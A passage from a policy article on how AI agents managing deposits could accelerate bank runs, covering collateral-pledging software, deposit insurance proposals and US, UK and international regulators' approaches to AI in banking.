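A list of a bank's assets also doesn't establish what they are worth or make them available. The software would show that the example bank had $58 billion of loans, but someone would still have to judge whether the borrowers would repay. A real-time display might have alerted the Fed weeks earlier that Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little collateral to it, but the display would not have transferred the bank's other assets to the Fed on the day of the run.

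Shared software could also give attackers a single target, since one flaw might expose every bank that used it. But Foster argues that defenders would know which software to protect first when a new AI model with strong hacking abilities appears, and that small banks would benefit along with the largest.

The project would also need common definitions. The Financial Data Transparency Act, passed in 2022, pushes regulators towards standard reporting. But Foster pointed out that two banks can report in the same file format and still define a troubled mortgage differently. He said regulators had been slow to carry out the law, and he planned a hearing on their progress.

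Foster had not introduced a bill when he gave the interview. He preferred to challenge the industry and open-source groups such as FINOS, which develops software for financial firms, to produce a working version within six months to a year. He said business groups had been "uniformly positive", though he had approached those groups himself, and support for the idea may weaken once someone has to pay for it.

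### Insuring more deposits

Higher deposit insurance would give depositors less reason to run. In May 2023, the FDIC compared three options: a higher limit for everyone, unlimited insurance, and a much higher limit for business payment accounts only. It considered the third option the most promising. Companies need these accounts to pay staff and suppliers, so a run on them does wide damage. A higher limit on savings would mostly protect people who could easily split their money among several banks.

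Congress would have to change the law to insure larger deposits. In 2025, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Angela Alsobrooks, a Democrat, proposed insuring up to $10 million in accounts that pay no interest. The largest banks would be excluded. If the company with $5 million at the example bank kept its money in such an account, the full amount would be insured, and the company's agent would have no reason to join a run.

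The largest depositors would still have a reason to run. A $10 million limit would have covered less than 1% of the average balance of Silicon Valley Bank's ten biggest depositors. Banks would also have to contribute $14 billion to the FDIC's fund for every additional $1 trillion insured to keep the fund at 1.40% of insured deposits.

The older objection to raising the insurance limit is that insured customers stop caring whether their bank is sound. AI agents could make this worse. If Congress raised the limit on interest-paying accounts, agents could send large sums to whichever insured bank paid the most, including a failing bank that urgently needed cash. The senators' bill avoids much of this problem by covering only accounts that pay no interest.

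Agents could also reduce uninsured deposits without a new law. A company with $5 million could spread it over 20 banks, with $250,000 at each. Deposit networks already do this for customers who ask, and an agent could keep the balances within the insurance limit every day. A company that did this before a run began would have little to fear from one. But spreading its money, even through a network, may not suit a company that relies on one bank for loans.

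### What US regulators have done

The US measures that would help most in a fast run, such as the Fed's easier process for pledging loans in advance, have little to do with AI policy. Regulators' work on AI has mainly covered the systems that banks themselves use.

In April, the Fed, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) revised their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the agencies had made clear that the revised guidance does not apply to generative or agentic AI. Her reasons were that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that new technology may need a different approach. According to the OCC (2026), the revised guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also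 said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Even if the guidance had covered agentic AI, it would not have applied to software that customers choose for themselves. For runs, the guidance is probably most useful when applied to the ordinary model a bank uses to predict how long deposits will stay. The example bank could pass every check on its own AI and still assume that customers take days to withdraw their money.

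Bowman also said that supervisors should concentrate on the problems that make banks fail. A fast run is one of those problems, but her speech doesn't mention deposits leaving. She was speaking at one of a series of AI roundtables held by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. Officials and private firms hold discussions at the roundtables but don't make rules there. Cook, who chairs the Fed Board's committee on financial stability, described new teams at the Fed that study risks from AI, cyberattacks and quantum computing. When she listed AI risks in May, she included trading, disrupted industries, borrowing for data centres and cyberattacks, but not bank runs.

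Examiners have started to ask banks about AI. In June, regulators were gathering information and not yet being prescriptive, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking about Chinese-developed models, agents used in cyber defence and control over autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Banks' answers to these questions would not show how many customers have given an agent access to their deposits.

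The most detailed document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued twelve days before Barr's speech. The title uses a recent executive order's term for what the OCC used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC tells examiners to consider what could happen if an agent fails rather than how advanced it is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

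That principle would suit customers' agents well, but the framework is about agents that banks deploy. It also creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Federal agencies spent the year leaving agentic AI out of their guidance, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

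The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked federal regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The request was about AI risks in general, but slow supervision was one of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to check that banks' AI systems operate safely. For runs, those tools would include asking a bank to show that it can borrow from the Fed within minutes.

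### Other countries

European authorities have also focused on other dangers. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they fear AI could disrupt banks and markets sooner than expected, according to the same October Reuters report. Better plans could also help in a run if they covered how a bank would raise cash in the first hour of the run.

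The UK raised its deposit insurance limit from £85,000 to £120,000 in December 2025. The increase mainly made up for inflation, and it still leaves most of a medium-sized company's cash uninsured.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has studied deposit runs and AI separately. In 2024, it published a report on depositor behaviour in the 2023 bank failures, including the role of social media and digital banking. It is now developing sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) said in July that the FSB aimed to finish its report on these practices by the end of the year. She chairs the committee responsible for the report, so she could ask it to consider agents that work for depositors as well as those that work for banks.
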